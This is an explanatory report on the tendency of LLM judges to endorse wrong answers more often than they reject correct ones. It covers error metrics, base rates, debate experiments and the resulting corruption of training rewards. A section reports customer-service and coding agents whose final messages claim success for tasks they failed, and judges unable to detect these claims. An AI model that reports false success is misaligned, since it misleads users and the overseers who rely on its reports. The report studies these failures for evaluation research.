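# Why LLM judges accept wrong answers more often than they reject right ones, and what this does to reward signals

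## How a judge's verdict becomes a reward, and the two ways it can be wrong

An LLM judge is a large language model that decides whether an answer, usually written by another model, is correct. Developers use judges to score benchmarks, filter output and train models. In training, software converts the judge's verdict into a number, the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to produce more of whatever received a high reward. The judge can err by accepting a wrong answer or by rejecting a correct one, and both errors carry over into the reward. In most settings where researchers have counted both, wrongful acceptances are more common. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, they made up roughly 60–65% of the three best judges' errors.

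### Why a model does the judging

Some tasks need no judge because a program can compare the last line of a maths solution with an answer key, or run submitted code against a set of tests. Training on rewards of this kind is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) write that the method is appealing because it is cheap, needs no human annotators and is reputed to be hard to game.

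Many of the tasks people want a model to do have no answer key. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives creative writing and the design of scientific experiments as examples. Human graders can score this work, but they are expensive, and developers typically collect their labels ahead of time, so the labels become more outdated as the model changes during training. A model judge can grade new output as it appears. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that feedback from humans or AI remains the predominant way to train when nobody can check quality directly, with a judge or a learned reward model supplying the score. Agents that operate a computer screen also need judges, because some of their tasks are too ambiguous for fixed rules. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes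 judges that read the log of an agent's actions and decide whether it completed the task.

LLM judges are also used when an answer key exists. A string-matching program may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2", but a language model can usually recognize the two as equal.

### One answer, from proposer to reward

A competitive programming problem might ask for a tree with certain properties. The proposer, the model that answers, writes a program. The judge receives the problem and the program, reasons in writing, and then gives a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". Software records the verdict as a 1 or a 0.

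In a training run, the proposer is also the policy, the model being trained. It commonly writes a group of answers to the same problem, and the training rule makes those that scored above the group's average more likely in future. The rule has no independent check on whether an answer is correct, so, as Gupta and Joshi point out, it amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including errors.

The tree problem comes from experiments by Elasky and colleagues. The judge accepted the program even though it passed only four of ten hidden tests. If this had been a training run, the faulty program would have earned the same reward as a perfect one.

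Only the hidden tests revealed the mistake. Researchers need to know the right answers to count a judge's errors, so they mostly measure judges on code, logic and mathematics, where judges are least needed. Elasky and colleagues chose 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, for this reason. They hypothesize that their results carry over to tasks no program can check.

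### Naming and counting the errors

Throughout, "positive" means that the judge endorses the answer. Verdict and truth then combine in four ways:

| | The answer is correct | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The judge accepts (reward 1)** | true positive | false positive, or false endorsement |
| **The judge rejects (reward 0)** | false negative, or false rejection | true negative |

Someone has to define "correct" before filling in the table. A lucky guess is correct if only the final answer counts, but if the reasoning must also be sound, rewarding that guess is a false positive, as Gupta and Joshi note.

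The false positive rate (FPR) is the fraction of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the fraction of correct answers that it rejects. Each rate is calculated from only one column of the table. A judge that accepts everything has an FPR of 100% and an FNR of zero.

Youden's J combines the two:

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

J is the average reward for a correct answer, 1 − FNR, minus the average reward for a wrong one, FPR. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often has a J of 0, whether it accepts nearly all of them or nearly none. If J is negative, wrong answers receive more reward on average than correct ones.

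Two further quantities depend on the answers as well as on the judge. Write p for the fraction of answers that are correct. Out of all answers, a fraction (1 − p)·FPR are false positives and a fraction p·FNR are false negatives. The false positive share, the portion of the judge's errors that are endorsements of wrong answers, is therefore:

False positive share = (1 − p)·FPR / [(1 − p)·FPR + p·FNR]

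Reward precision is the fraction of rewarded answers that deserve the reward:

Reward precision = p·(1 − FNR) / [p·(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)·FPR]

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses precision to measure how useful a judge is as a filter. Suppose a system keeps sampling answers until the judge accepts one. With unlimited attempts, the chance that the accepted answer is correct equals the judge's precision, and the judge's benefit is its precision minus p.

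The last measure is macro-F1, which Elasky and colleagues use for their main results. An F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For a given class, precision is the share of answers the judge put in that class that belong there, and recall is the share of answers belonging there that the judge found. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the classes "correct" and "wrong". Elasky and colleagues prefer it to accuracy because accuracy makes a judge that always gives the same verdict look better than it is.

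Papers differ in what they call a false positive and a false negative. Some treat the judge as a detector of flaws, so "positive" means "flaw found". Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, does this, calling the rejection of a sound proof a false positive and the acceptance of a flawed one a false negative. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), which also concerns proof checking, uses the opposite labels. It counts the 95 valid proofs that the model GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected as false negatives, which would be false positives under Sun's convention.

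Error rates also depend on the denominator. Elasky and colleagues report errors as percentages of all answers. In one of their debate experiments, the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, endorsed a wrong answer in 8.7% of all cases. But the stronger proposer, Qwen3.5-122B, got only about 26% of the problems wrong, so the false positive rate as defined here, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted, was roughly one in three.

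### The same judge on an easy and a hard task set

An invented example shows how much the false positive share can change while the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones on every task. It grades 1,000 answers to easy problems, 900 of them correct, and 1,000 answers to hard problems, 300 of them correct.

| | Easy set (p = 0.9) | Hard set (p = 0.3) |
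|---|---|---|
| False positives | 30 of 100 wrong answers | 210 of 700 wrong answers |
| False negatives | 90 of 900 correct answers | 30 of 300 correct answers |
| False positive share | 25% | 87.5% |
| Reward precision | 96% | 56% |
| Accuracy | 88% | 76% |
| Youden's J | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

On the easy set this judge looks too strict, since three quarters of its errors are rejections. On the hard set it looks too lenient. The two kinds of error are equally common when (1 − p)·FPR equals p·FNR, which for these rates happens when 75% of the answers are correct. The share of errors that are rejections is therefore a poor measure of a judge's leniency unless the proposer's success rate is reported with it.

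The precision row is the most relevant to training. On the hard set, 44% of the judge's rewards go to wrong answers, even though the judge is no worse at grading there than on the easy set. Filtering with the judge still helps more on the hard set, where it raises the fraction of correct answers from 30% to 56%, than on the easy set, where the fraction rises from 90% to 96%.

The example also supports the complaint about accuracy. A judge that accepted every answer in the easy set would be right 90% of the time, more often than the judge in the table, but its verdicts would give the training procedure no information about which answers are correct. Its J would be 0 and its macro-F1 about 0.47.

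Something like this happens with real models. *CLUE* (2025), a paper on a different method of checking solutions, used OpenAI's GPT-4o as a baseline judge. GPT-4o often accepted incorrect solutions, and its results appeared considerably better when the solutions came from the more capable of two solvers. The paper attributes this to the base rate, since the better solver produced more correct solutions and a judge that tends to accept solutions gets those right.

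### What the judge gets to read

Error rates also depend on what the judge is shown. In the simplest setup, answer-only judging, the judge sees the task and the proposed answer, with no argument for or against it. Elasky and colleagues call this "opening-only consultancy" and consider it the closest match to an ordinary model judge used for rewards.

A second option is to give the judge a reference answer. If the reference is trustworthy, the judge only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, which is easier than solving the problem. But somebody must already know the answer, so this option can't be used for the tasks that first made model judges attractive.

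In consultancy, the judge also reads the proposer's defence of its answer, and no one argues against it. Some earlier experiments assigned the consultant a position, sometimes one it would not have endorsed, which can make consultancy look worse than it is. Elasky and colleagues use the open version, in which the proposer defends its own answer.

Proposer-critic debate adds another model, the critic, which reads the proposer's answer and tells the judge whether it agrees and why. In the protocol of Elasky and colleagues, the proposer and critic then each give two speeches. They speak simultaneously in each round, so neither can respond to the other until the next round, and the judge reads everything before ruling on the proposer's answer. A shorter variant shows the judge only the answer and the critic's opening statement. Because the critic is free to agree, its choice of side is itself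 evidence. In many older debate experiments, the second debater had to oppose the first, so its opposition alone gave the judge no information.

Elasky and colleagues keep the proposer's initial answer fixed across all these formats, so any change in the verdicts comes from the added text. They also choose a judge weaker than the proposer to test whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In one pairing, the judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, solved only 12.5% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles by itself, while the proposer, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5%.

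### Early observations, 2023 and 2024

Researchers noticed that judges are lenient toward wrong answers soon after they began using LLMs as judges. The two studies below are historical, and developers have long since replaced the models in them.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is best known for showing that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time. It also reports a small test on mathematics, in which GPT-4 compared two weak models' answers to ten questions. The models were LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, and GPT-4 saw each pair of answers in both orders, for a total of 20 trials. With the default prompt, it called a wrong answer correct in 14 trials. When the prompt told it to solve the problem first, it failed in 6, and in many cases its own working repeated the mistake in the answers it was grading. The researchers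 then had GPT-4 solve each problem without seeing the answers and added its solution to the judging prompt as a reference. With that reference, it failed in 3.

GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, so lack of ability cannot be the whole explanation. Zheng and colleagues thought that the answers it was shown had misled it. Their test shows that a strong judge of the day often endorsed wrong answers, but because they counted only false endorsements, it cannot show that the judge rejected right answers less often.

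A year later, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) counted both kinds of error in *Judging the Judges*. Thirteen judges, eleven of them language models, graded nine other models' answers to 400 trivia questions. The judges had reference answers, and humans supplied the true grades. To estimate what they called leniency bias, they assumed that a judge applies the grading criteria properly with some probability and otherwise guesses at random, choosing "correct" with probability P₊. Their formula for the probability of proper judging is equivalent to Youden's J, and P₊ equals FPR / (FPR + FNR), which is the share of the judge's errors that would be false positives if exactly half the answers were correct.

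P₊ was above one half for ten of the eleven language models. It was 0.69 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.90 for Llama-3 70B and 0.99 for Llama-2 70B. The exception was JudgeLM-7B, a model fine-tuned for judging, at 0.19.

The paper also reports that the judges closest to the human graders tended to produce more false negatives than false positives. For GPT-4 Turbo, the base rate reconciles this with the leniency finding. Humans marked about 70% of the answers correct, and at that p, a P₊ of 0.69 makes just under half of the errors false positives. Llama-3 70B is an exception. By the same arithmetic, about 80% of its errors were false positives. It also gave all nine models higher scores than the humans did, which is possible only if the wrong answers it accepted outnumbered the correct ones it rejected.

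## How large a share of judge errors are endorsements of wrong answers

The most detailed recent count of both kinds of error comes from the debate experiments of Elasky and colleagues, who tested 20 combinations of models and format. In 17 of them, the judge made more errors by endorsing wrong answers than by rejecting correct ones, and in 14, endorsements of wrong answers made up at least 70% of its errors. In the format closest to an ordinary reward judge, where the judge sees only the answer, the average share is lower, about 60%. *SLMJury* finds a similar share on quite different tasks.

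### Twenty combinations of models and format

The experiments used five pairs of models, each with a stronger proposer and a weaker judge from the same developer. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6. On CodeContests+, a collection of competitive programming problems, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B judged Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3.5-35B, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B judged gpt-oss-120B. A puzzle answer counted as correct if it matched the target grid exactly, and code if it passed the hidden tests.

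Each pair was tested in the four formats in the columns below, which produced about 12,900 verdicts. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of all answers that were false positives, the second is the percentage that were false negatives, and the number in brackets is the share of errors that were false positives.

| Proposer / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
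|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash, puzzles | 13.3 / 10.8 (55%) | 18.3 / 0.8 (96%) | 9.2 / 0.0 (100%) | 8.3 / 0.0 (100%) |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5, puzzles | 16.0 / 21.0 (43%) | 27.7 / 2.5 (92%) | 19.2 / 0.8 (96%) | 18.5 / 0.8 (96%) |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B, code | 13.0 / 3.7 (78%) | 13.5 / 4.6 (75%) | 14.9 / 3.2 (82%) | 13.5 / 3.4 (80%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B, code | 17.0 / 4.7 (79%) | 16.0 / 3.5 (82%) | 7.9 / 3.4 (70%) | 8.7 / 3.4 (72%) |
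| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, code | 11.3 / 13.8 (45%) | 13.3 / 10.3 (56%) | 11.1 / 11.4 (49%) | 14.9 / 7.5 (67%) |

The six cells below 70% are the two puzzle judges when they saw only the answer, and the weakest pair in every format.

The count of 14 out of 20 is weaker evidence than it appears, because each judge ruled on largely the same answers four times. The 20 cells amount to five pairs of models on two sets of tasks. The average false positive share is close to 80% in each of the three formats that add text from a consultant or critic, compared with 60% when the judge sees only the answer. Only two of the five answer-only judges reach 70%.

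The puzzle rows are also based on few errors. All ten of Gemini 3 Flash's errors in full debate were endorsements (95% confidence interval about 72% to 100%). When Opus 4.5 judged the answer alone, 19 of its 44 errors were endorsements (30% to 58%). The estimates in the code cells are much more precise because each is based on between 110 and 270 errors.

The table's counts for Gemini 3 Flash in the answer-only format, 16 false positives and 13 false negatives, may be wrong. They would give a macro-F1 score of about 0.74, but Elasky and colleagues report 0.719. That score and a separate breakdown in the same paper both fit 20 false positives and 9 false negatives. With those counts, the total number of errors would be the same but false positives would make up 69% of them, so the count of 14 would stand.

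These counts date from May 2026. In June the team added three pairings on competition mathematics, for a total of eight. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives macro-F1 scores for 721 to 745 maths problems per pairing. The answer-only judges scored between 0.63 and 0.75, similar to the judges on code and puzzles. But the post reports only changes in accuracy and macro-F1, and doesn't separate endorsements of wrong answers from rejections of right ones, so the share of each in mathematics is unknown.

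### The same results as error rates

For the answer-only format, the next table converts these percentages of all answers into error rates using the proposers' success rates. The figures for the code pairs are approximate because the number of problems differs slightly between formats.

| Judge, answer only | Answers that are correct | False positive rate | False negative rate | False positive share | Reward precision |
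|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 36% | 17% | 55% | 79% |
| Opus 4.5 | 61% | 40% | 35% | 43% | 71% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 40% | 5% | 78% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 64% | 6% | 79% | 80% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 32% | 21% | 45% | 82% |

All five judges were more likely to accept a given wrong answer than to reject a given correct one. This includes Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-4B, whose rejections outnumber their endorsements only because most of the answers were correct. With s as the false positive share and p as the fraction of correct answers, the earlier formula for the share rearranges to:

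FPR / FNR = [s / (1 − s)] × [p / (1 − p)]

If more than half of a judge's errors are endorsements of wrong answers, and at least half the answers are correct, its false positive rate must be higher than its false negative rate. This may not hold if most answers are wrong. In these experiments every proposer was right more than 60% of the time, so judges had fewer wrong answers to endorse than right answers to reject, which made a share above one half less likely.

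Between 17% and 29% of the answers these judges accepted were wrong. Keeping only the answers that Qwen3.5-35B accepted would raise the share of correct answers only from 74% to 80%.

Two judges can be about equally informative and still make very different errors. Youden's J is 0.25 for Opus 4.5 and 0.29 for Qwen3.5-35B. Opus 4.5 accepted wrong answers and rejected correct ones at similar rates, while Qwen3.5-35B rejected almost no correct answers and accepted nearly two thirds of the wrong ones.

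The imbalance remained when a stronger model gave the verdict. Each judge is weaker than the model it judges, but the critic in the same experiments is the same model as the proposer, and its choice to agree or disagree is a verdict like the judge's. False positives made up most of the critics' errors in all five pairings, from 55% for Qwen3.5-35B to 92% for Opus 4.6, and the critics accepted between 22% and 53% of the wrong answers. On the puzzles, the imbalance was greater for the critics than for the answer-only judges. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model strength, because a critic that shares the proposer's weights may also share the misunderstanding that led to the wrong answer.

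### What the labels and the prompt contribute

A false positive is counted when the judge accepts an answer that the answer key marks wrong, but sometimes the key is wrong. Elasky and colleagues found this in an earlier round of experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks. The judge's false positive rate appeared to be 30% when it saw only the answer and 90% in debate. They read the transcripts and traced the increase to faults in the benchmark.

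One task asks for a series of values covering a range of dates, and its description says both end dates are inclusive. The range 1 to 10 January should therefore give ten values, but the test required nine. Two debaters each wrote code that returned ten, and the judge endorsed both answers. Both failed the tests, so two correct verdicts were counted as false positives.

An audit, mostly by language models, found at least one fault in 646 of the tasks. It recorded 358 cases of broken tests, 243 of tests that were too weak, and 552 descriptions that allowed more than one reading. When a test fails good code, the judge's correct acceptance of that code is counted as a false positive. A test that is too easy to pass hides real false positives, because code that the judge wrongly accepted counts as correct.

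This is why the May study used only CodeContests+ and ARC-AGI-2, whose checks its authors considered faithful to the task. Elasky and colleagues also dropped two other datasets, APPS and Omni-MATH, because of the quality of their answers, and had to correct the labels in one of the maths datasets they kept. Any very high false positive rate reported on an unaudited benchmark deserves some suspicion.

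The prompt is another possible source of false positives. The judges were instructed to lean toward "correct" when in doubt and to rule a solution wrong only if they had a concrete failing input. Both instructions seem to encourage false positives. The judges were also instructed to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example themselves, which would push the other way.

Elasky and colleagues removed all of these clauses and reran the Qwen3.5-35B judge on code, and its answer-only macro-F1 rose from 0.66 to 0.75. They suggest that the sceptical clauses had been pushing the judge to overrule correct answers, but the error counts don't support this as the main explanation. Under the original prompt, false rejections were only 4.7% of all answers, and eliminating them all would have raised macro-F1 to about 0.71. The rest of the gain must have come from fewer false endorsements.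 If false rejections stayed at 4.7%, false endorsements would have had to fall from 17% of all answers to about 13%, which would make them roughly 73% of the judge's errors.

So the original prompt probably inflated the count for this judge but didn't create the imbalance. The effect doesn't generalize to other judges. The simpler prompt made almost no difference with the larger Qwen3.5-122B. With gpt-oss-20B, it lowered macro-F1 from 0.79 to 0.72, partly because the model more often produced verdicts the software could not read.

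### Small judges with the answer in front of them

*SLMJury* tests 16 judges with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics card. Each judge graded 64,824 answers from two older models, Qwen2.5-32B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, to questions from eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Unlike the judges in the debate experiments, these judges had a reference answer, and for some maths problems they also had a full worked solution.

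The 60–65% figure is the share of errors that were endorsements of wrong answers. It covers the three most accurate judges, Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, when they had to reply within ten tokens, which is enough for little more than the word "correct" or "incorrect". Phi-4, the most accurate at 89.55%, made roughly 6,800 errors, and somewhat more than 4,000 of them were endorsements of wrong answers. If exactly half of the answers had been correct, a share of 60–65% would mean a false positive rate 1.5 to 1.9 times the false negative rate. If 80% had been correct, it would be 6 to 7.5 times as high. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the two answering models were right 95% and 82% of the time, so the two error rates there could be much further apart than one would expect from the 60–65% share.

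The judge accepted surprisingly many wrong answers given that it had the reference answers, but some of those answers may have been mislabeled. The software had to extract each final answer from free text before comparing it with the reference, and it marked the answer incorrect when extraction failed. If the judge understood the text and accepted a correct answer that had been marked this way, its verdict would be counted as a false positive.

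The results on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a short passage continues, look consistent with this. The top three judges scored 79.4%, 79.4% and 79.5%. *SLMJury* attributes the low scores to the common sense the test demands, but a judge shown the right option shouldn't need much. Either strong judges fail on the same fifth of the items or many labels are wrong. The results from combining judges look consistent with this too. The best of ten three-judge panels reached 89.61%, just 0.06 points above Phi-4 alone, so the judges' recorded errors overlap heavily.

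The causes of the false rejections were easier to identify. In some cases, the judge rejected competition maths solutions that used unusual notation or derivations. In others, it misread the context of questions about pronouns or popular misconceptions.

*SLMJury* also shows that instructions can strongly affect which errors a weak judge makes. When the researchers told LLaMA-3.1-8B to be lenient and give partial credit, its ten-token accuracy dropped from 86.8% to 76.6% because it began accepting wrong answers whose reasoning looked plausible. Telling Phi-4-mini to be strict, when it had room to reason at length, lowered its accuracy by 12 points because it rejected correct answers. Qwen3-14B's ten-token accuracy changed by less than 0.2 points under either instruction. The prompt's tone is therefore unlikely to explain why the best small judges lean toward acceptance.

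### Feedback on student programs, and why accuracy hides the problem

A judge can be right more than nine times out of ten and still miss most errors. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) show this in *Beyond Consensus*, using a task that has no simple answer key. They collected 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students and had 14 language models write feedback on them. The same 14 models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid, given the assignment, the student's code, a corrected version and the test results. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models.

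Most judges recognized more than 96% of the valid feedback and less than 25% of the invalid feedback. In this report's terms, their false negative rate was below 4% and their false positive rate was above 75%. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so these rates may well be out of date.

Only 453 of the 5,973 labelled items, about 7.5%, were invalid, so accuracy fails here for the same reason as on the easy set in the earlier example. The next table applies three sets of error rates to those items. The first row is for a judge that accepts everything, the second is for a judge exactly at the two thresholds above, and the third uses the rates that Jain and colleagues measured for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That model was the exception among their judges. It recognized 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the highest share of any judge, and 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest.

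| Judge | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy | False positive share | Reward precision | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 453 | 0 | 92.4% | 100% | 92.4% | 0 |
| 96% of valid, 25% of invalid recognized | 340 | 221 | 90.6% | 61% | 94.0% | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates | 211 | 894 | 81.5% | 19% | 95.6% | 0.37 |

Accuracy ranks the three judges in reverse order of how informative their verdicts are. The judge that never rejects anything comes first, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most informative, comes last by nine points. A developer who chose a judge by its agreement with human labels on data like these would choose a lenient one.

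The second row also implies that any judge that recognizes at least 96% of the valid items and at most 25% of the invalid ones must have a false positive share of at least 61% here. A judge at that limit accepts three quarters of the bad feedback, even though its false positive share looks moderate and is close to those in *SLMJury* and the answer-only debate results.

The share is misleading in the opposite way for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Four fifths of its errors would be rejections of valid feedback, which makes it look harsh, but it would still accept 46.5% of the invalid feedback.

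Jain and colleagues stress that judges usually overestimate how good a model's feedback is, but the largest error they report for an individual judge is an underestimate. Human experts found 92.8% of Qwen Coder Plus's feedback valid, while the judges' estimates ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%. The lowest estimate was 17.6 points too low. A judge that accepted all the feedback would have been only 7.2 points too high, because only 7.2% of it was invalid. A small error in a benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a judge can recognize bad answers.

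The judges also tended to miss the same invalid items. About 58% of the valid items were correctly recognized by all 14 judges, but only 2% of the invalid ones were. More than a quarter of the invalid items were accepted by every judge. This limits how much a vote among the judges could help, and it means that some bad feedback would earn a reward whichever of these models did the judging.

### Agents that report success when they have failed

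An agent that acts on a user's behalf can also be wrong by saying it has done something it hasn't. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success. For example, an airline agent might say it has issued a refund when the database has no record of one.

The main data come from tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. A program scores each run by comparing the final state of the database with the state the task required, so the score doesn't depend on what the agent says. Of 9,876 recorded runs, 1,730 failed. In 616 of the failures the agent's last message claimed success, in 753 it admitted the failure or handed the customer over, and in the remaining 361 it was ambiguous. Advani sorted the messages by their wording, and a human check of 200 of them matched the sorting in 91.5% of cases.

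There were 8,146 real successes and far fewer false ones. A monitor that accepted every reported success would be right 93% of the time, so accuracy is as uninformative here as it was for the student feedback. Advani instead used AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

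Five judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, assessed about 95 false successes and 105 real ones under several prompts. Some prompts required a checklist or a turn-by-turn review of the conversation, and one included the full task specification. No combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks outside its training data, so the transcripts contained usable clues.

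AUROC measures how well a judge ranks cases, regardless of where the judge draws the line between yes and no, so a judge with an AUROC of 0.65 could accept nearly everything or reject nearly everything. A separate result points toward false endorsement. Transcripts that contained the vocabulary of completed actions received "completed" scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher, whatever the real outcome, and false successes contain that vocabulary by definition. False successes also exclude failures that the agent admitted, which are presumably easier to catch, so a judge's false positive rate over all failures could be lower than these results suggest.

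Advani reports an even lower score, 0.54, for judges on AppWorld, where coding agents carry out tasks in simulated apps for email, shopping and payments. All 200 runs in the test set were failures. The agent claimed success in 100 of them and reported failure in the other 100, and the judges had to say whether the task had been completed. The right answer was always "no", so a perfect judge would have treated both groups alike and scored close to 0.5. The score therefore doesn't show how often the judges accepted a failed task.

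## What judges do when they accept a wrong answer

A judge has to give a verdict even if its checking finds nothing. That verdict then depends on how the judge was checking, which may explain why judges accept wrong answers more often than they reject right ones.

If a judge checks an answer by searching for flaws, it accepts by default and rejects only when it finds one. Any wrong answer whose flaws it misses becomes a false positive. If the judge instead solves the task itself and accepts only a matching answer, it rejects by default, and it will reject a correct answer whenever its own solution is wrong.

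For the searching judge, let d be the chance of finding the flaw in a wrong answer and f the chance of reporting a flaw in a correct one. For the solving judge, let a be the chance of solving the problem, and m the chance that it gives the same wrong answer as the proposer when both are wrong. If each problem has one right answer, and a is the same whether or not the proposer succeeded, then:

| | False positive rate | False negative rate |
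|---|---|---|
| **Searches for a flaw** | 1 − d | f |
| **Solves and compares** | (1 − a)·m | 1 − a |

A judge that finds the flaw in 60% of wrong answers and invents a flaw in 5% of correct ones has a false positive rate of 40% and a false negative rate of 5%. A judge that solves 60% of problems, and whose wrong answers match the proposer's one time in ten, has a false positive rate of 4% and a false negative rate of 40%. The two are about equally informative, with a Youden's J of 0.55 and 0.56, but the first is much more likely to accept a wrong answer and the second is much more likely to reject a correct one.

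This is an interpretation of what judges do, and real judges probably mix the two procedures. In Elasky and colleagues' version, judges accept wrong answers because they do too little work and reject right ones because they do the wrong work.

Their puzzle results suggest that the judges mainly looked for flaws in the proposed grid or let it guide their own solution, rather than solving the puzzle independently and comparing grids. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles by itself, and its proposer got about 63% of them right. Even if the proposer also solved every puzzle the judge could solve, a judge that accepted only matching grids would have rejected about 80% of the correct answers. Gemini 3 Flash rejected 17% of them when it saw only the answer. For Opus 4.5, which solved 28.8% by itself, the same calculation gives a rejection rate of at least half, but it rejected 35%.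 Both judges also accepted more than a third of the wrong grids, which would almost never match a grid worked out independently.

### Making the judge answer first

A more direct test is to keep the judge and change the procedure. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3 models judge answers to school maths problems from GSM8K without a reference answer. The judge could see the proposed answer in both versions of the test. It accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when the prompt told it to work the problem out with the proposed answer in view, and 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one.

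The judge could solve about 93% of the problems, so lack of ability explains little of its 71.9% false positive rate. If it had worked independently of the proposed answer, it would have accepted a wrong answer only after making the same mistake, and the rate could not have exceeded about 7%. Zhou concludes that the proposed answer had leaked into the judge's solution. In the 2023 maths test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4's working also repeated the mistakes it was grading. The problems in Zhou's experiment were easy for the judge, though, and most of the answers were wrong because the model that wrote them had to answer without reasoning. These conditions suited a judge that solves the problem first.

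A judge that solves the problem first can still accept a wrong answer. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, had Claude Sonnet 5 write small Python programs. An automatic search kept the programs with the best scores, and the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, supplied half of each score. One task was to merge number ranges that overlap or touch. In two runs of 96 programs each, 90 and 93 programs scored highly but failed a hidden set of tests. The winning program merged the ranges 1 to 2 and 3 to 4, which do not touch. The judge found the line responsible, correctly described what it did, and gave it as a reason for a perfect score.

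This judge noticed the flaw but mistook it for a feature, so a false positive doesn't always mean that a judge missed the error. When the judge had to write its own solution first, no faulty program scored highly in either run.

On a second task, reading durations from text, the same change raised the number of faulty programs with high scores from 37 to 50 and from 41 to 75. The judge's own solution accepted malformed durations, so programs with the same fault matched it. In the notation above, m was high, and solving and comparing protects a judge from false positives only when m is low.

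### What the written verdicts contain

Judges usually explain their verdicts, so their reasoning can be compared with this account. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read verdicts from their experiments and fill in a questionnaire on each. For the puzzles it read all the verdicts from both pairings. For code it read about 20 for each combination of verdict and truth from the Qwen3.5-35B judge, and verdicts on the same problems from the other two judges. They sorted the results into four modes of reasoning:

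| Mode | What the judge does | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does its own work, such as tracing the code, deriving the rule, building a counterexample, or solving and comparing | 61–98% of correct verdicts when the judge sees only the answer |
| Shortcut | Restates someone's claim as if that were a check, or gives a verdict with no work shown | 92–100% of false positives on code from gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B |
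| Frame inheritance | Takes over the proposer's rule or expected output and checks against that instead of the task | 89–100% of false positives on puzzles, and 9–51% of those on code from Qwen3.5-35B |
| Rationalisation | Builds a plausible argument for the wrong verdict | 67–100% of false negatives |

The ranges cover different judges and formats, including formats in which the judge also read arguments about the answer.

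One puzzle illustrates frame inheritance. The proposer described its grid as four quadrants, each a copy or mirror image of the input. The judge checked the grid against this description row by row, marked every row correct and accepted the answer. The description was wrong, and 165 cells of the grid differed from the target. One of the puzzle's worked examples contradicted the description, but the judge never tested the description on it.

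The equivalent shortcut on code is to run only the test cases someone else has supplied, which judges did in 35–70% of false positives on code. A shortcut can also look like careful work. For a problem where the input 0 should give 1, gpt-oss-20B, acting as the judge, wrote a table of checks in which the program handled 0 as a special case and printed 1. The program has no such case and prints 4, but the judge accepted it with a stated confidence of 0.99.

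These observations are consistent with false positives coming from a weak search, in which the judge checks, or appears to check, some of the answer but not the part that is wrong. They don't show which method the judge used, though, because the "verification" mode includes both searching for a counterexample and solving the task to compare answers.

The rationalisation rate is weaker evidence than it looks. The prompt required judges to give a concrete failing input before calling a program wrong, so a judge that rejected a correct program had to make up a false argument. Rationalisation is defined as giving such an argument, so a high rate among false negatives is close to guaranteed. Some rates also come from very few cases. When the puzzle judges saw more than the answer, each format produced at most three false negatives, so a rate of 100% can come from a single transcript.

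One model did all the labelling, and Elasky and colleagues had not checked its labels against human ones. The questionnaire was different for each type of error, so it showed the model which verdicts were wrong before the model described the reasoning. The model also reviewed a judge from its own family, Opus 4.5. Elasky and colleagues therefore put more weight on large differences between judges than on the rates themselves.

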